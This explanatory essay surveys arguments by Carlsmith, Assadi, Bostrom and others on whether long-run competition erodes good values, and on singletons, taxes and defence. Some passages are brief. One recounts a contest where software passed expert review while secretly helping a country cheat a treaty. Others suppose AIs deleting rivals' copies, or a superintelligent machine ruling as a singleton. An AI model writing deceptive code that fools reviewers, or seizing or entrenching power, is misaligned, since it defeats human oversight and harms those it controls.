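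Agreements are harder to reach when the sides have different information or cannot commit to keeping them. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so that country gets 60% of the disputed land. The land makes it stronger, and it may soon demand more. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit money they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it.

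AI agents might find it easier to make commitments if they could read each other's code, but code can mislead an expert. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software for a fictional nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest to expert judges while helping one country cheat. The winning program could report a genuine warhead when an object contained only a tiny amount of nuclear material, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

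### Agents that only want to expand

Agreements help less with Carlsmith's other problem, in which some values have an advantage. Optimists about this problem rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith traces to an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values are at no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works for others. An agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they used them.

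Some of the spenders could have saved everything for 250 periods. Their wealth would have grown as fast as the savers' and ended up about 98 times that of the spenders who spent 10% each period. They could then have spent far more on good things, but they would have had to wait and still want those things at the end.

Carlsmith describes agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls their values "locust-like", a term he later regrets because it compares them to pests. On reaching a galaxy, they might burn nearly all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Other agents cannot copy this strategy without giving up what they want. Even an agent that only wanted paperclips would refuse, because it would have almost nothing left to make them from.

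A 1% advantage in speed could have an enormous effect over long distances. Suppose two civilisations start ten light-years apart, in space that is not expanding, and neither can block the other. The slower one would get first to the stars in a region about 1,000 light-years across, and the faster one would get first to all the others. However, a 1% advantage might not be available. A ship that already travels at 99% of the speed of light can go only about 1% faster, however much fuel it burns.

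In the earlier table, an agreement not to burn resources gives an ordinary civilisation 50 units to use instead of 40. An agent that cares only about territory has 50 units either way, so it gains nothing from the agreement. The ordinary civilisation could still try offering it 55 units of territory in exchange for not burning resources, and use the remaining 45 itself. But the extra territory would make the expansionist agent stronger, and Carlsmith's locusts also value burning resources for its own sake.

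The assumption could also fail in less exotic ways. Some agents might refuse to lie or steal while their rivals did both. Good agents might have to protect fragile human bodies, or spend resources making sure their successors shared their values. Agents that stopped to reflect might lose to hastier ones, even if the hastier ones were making mistakes by their own standards. The most competitive strategy might also require tyranny or suffering.

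An audience member pointed out that failures of the assumption could also hurt agents with bad values. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted his argument is "a little cheat-sy" because he can pick the rival that makes it work. Competition might never produce agents with purely locust-like values, but he expects pressure in that direction, since an agent that starts to value power and growth for their own sake may gain an advantage over one that values them only as means.

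### Would defence be easier than attack?

Agents with good values would not have to win every contest if they could keep what they had. Assadi thinks that a strong enough advantage for defenders would let groups ignore their competitors. These groups might compete hard at first and turn to what they valued once they were safe, an argument he traces to the researcher Carl Shulman. The expansion of the universe may help, because in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

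A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. On this view, locust-like agents left to compete freely would take little if defence has the advantage and nearly everything if it doesn't, so letting them compete would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith says he is not an expert on the physics but is surprised by how confident people are about it.

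Assadi's historical example supports both sides. The sea protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands from farmers for thousands of years, but this protection weakened once ships could reach the islands. A defence would have to withstand all later technology to protect a way of life permanently.

A strong defence also protects only what someone already holds. If nobody can take a galaxy from its first owner, getting there first matters even more, which favours the fastest colonists. The 20% estimate therefore seems too low unless agents with good values can also expand nearly as fast as their rivals.

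### Taxes, subsidies and limits on copying

Bostrom considers two ways of protecting eudaemonic agents, his term for those that keep consciousness and worthwhile activities. The first is to prevent other kinds of agents from arising. He thinks this would fail, because learning and new combinations of modules could always produce such agents, and some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. A society that prevented all such change would have to be completely static.

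The other option is to change what succeeds. A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their thinking, but Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remain whole. Outsourcing would then continue where it was most useful. Not every agent would need to be eudaemonic, since unconscious machines could add to the resources available to eudaemonic agents.

In the spenders and savers example, a tax could do this. If the government took about 0.9% of the savers' wealth each period and gave it to the spenders, both groups' wealth would grow by 9% and each would keep half of the total. Savers would have kept average spending at 5% if they had made the same transfer voluntarily.

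Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not protect eudaemonic agents without such a policy. Powerful rivals might steal from eudaemonic agents or influence the law in their own favour, and the values of eudaemonic agents might change over time. Protection also faces a free-rider problem. A million people might all want worthwhile lives to continue in the distant future, but each could see that their contribution would make almost no difference, so they might all spend their money on something else.

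A tax alone would not prevent a return to subsistence if both groups could copy themselves without limit. Someone would also have to restrict copying, and the form of the restriction would matter. Alexander describes an experiment in which researchers killed off insect populations that grew too large and rewarded those that stayed small, hoping that the insects would evolve to have fewer young. Instead, the insects evolved to eat one another's young. A law limiting the total number of AIs in each company or country could likewise favour AIs that deleted their rivals' copies. Such a limit might also encourage developers to build fewer but larger AIs that used just as many resources.

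### A world without rivals

A country that taxed its savers would fall behind one that did not. Suppose two countries start equally rich. One has the tax and grows by 9% a period, while the other contains only savers and grows by 10%. After 250 periods, the untaxed country would be almost ten times as rich. It might then conquer its neighbour, or the neighbour might drop the tax well before then to keep up.

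This is why Bostrom thinks only a "singleton" could control evolution for long. A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making power at the highest level can prevent challenges from inside or outside. With no rivals to overtake it, it could adopt policies that slowed its growth. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Bostrom (2006) says in *What is a singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

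A singleton would also have to control its distant colonies. Bostrom suggests that it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and that it could delay expansion until it knew how to do this reliably. This resembles breeders' control over their animals, but it would have to work for millions of years without supervision.

Assadi thinks a singleton is not the only way to prevent an evolutionary future. He says a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could also prevent it. Bostrom would count a stable enough alliance as a singleton, so the two disagree mainly about defence. If defenders were safe, a slow-growing country could keep its tax even with a much richer neighbour.

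Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower limit on the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that no world government will form, a 60% chance that cooperation will also fail in that case, and a 50% chance that defence will then be too weak. If only a world government, cooperation or strong enough defence can prevent an evolutionary future, the probability of such a future is at least 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18%. These numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi does not offer his own. He argues that anyone who dismisses the risk must be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will be met.

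Bostrom sees a long trend towards political integration and thinks a singleton would be its natural end point. Assadi mentions the same trend, but replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can still support life. A singleton might also meet a civilisation from elsewhere that had never restrained competition. Carlsmith accepts that the singleton would then probably lose or have to join an arms race, though he guesses that life is too rare for them ever to meet.

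### The dangers of control

Assadi calls the loss of humanity's potential through competition "value erosion", a term he credits to the researcher Allan Dafoe. A future would count as an example if it fell far short of what it could have been, even if it still had some value. But a future under a bad government could fall just as far short, and a bad government with enough power to prevent value erosion would be hard to remove.

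Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a worldwide dictatorship might last. Its rulers would see no freer country that might change their minds, and they could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make them more secure, because banning all change is easier than judging which changes are dangerous. Hanson worries that a world government might also decay, as companies and legal systems often do, with no competitor to replace it.

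Carlsmith compares trying to suppress future competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He points out that people tend to imagine the kind of control they would like, when the actual control could be incompetent, uniform or totalitarian, and could end learning and experiment. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on agents with locust-like values.

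Another member of Carlsmith's audience proposed restraining only those agents, which would be less dangerous than controlling everything. This would work if they were the only serious threat and if someone could recognise them. But an agent that cared slightly more about growth than its neighbours did would be much harder to identify than one that cared only about growth, and competition might favour many small steps towards caring more about growth.

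Assadi also doubts how much anyone can do. If competition has usually overridden people's choices, there is more reason to fear value erosion, but a decision made today is also less likely to prevent it. He measures tractability by how much the best realistic effort would reduce the risk. An effort that lowered the chance of value erosion from 40% to 37% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 5% would do more harm than good unless value erosion was considerably worse than tyranny. He therefore suggests that cooperation between independent powers may be a more promising goal than a world government.
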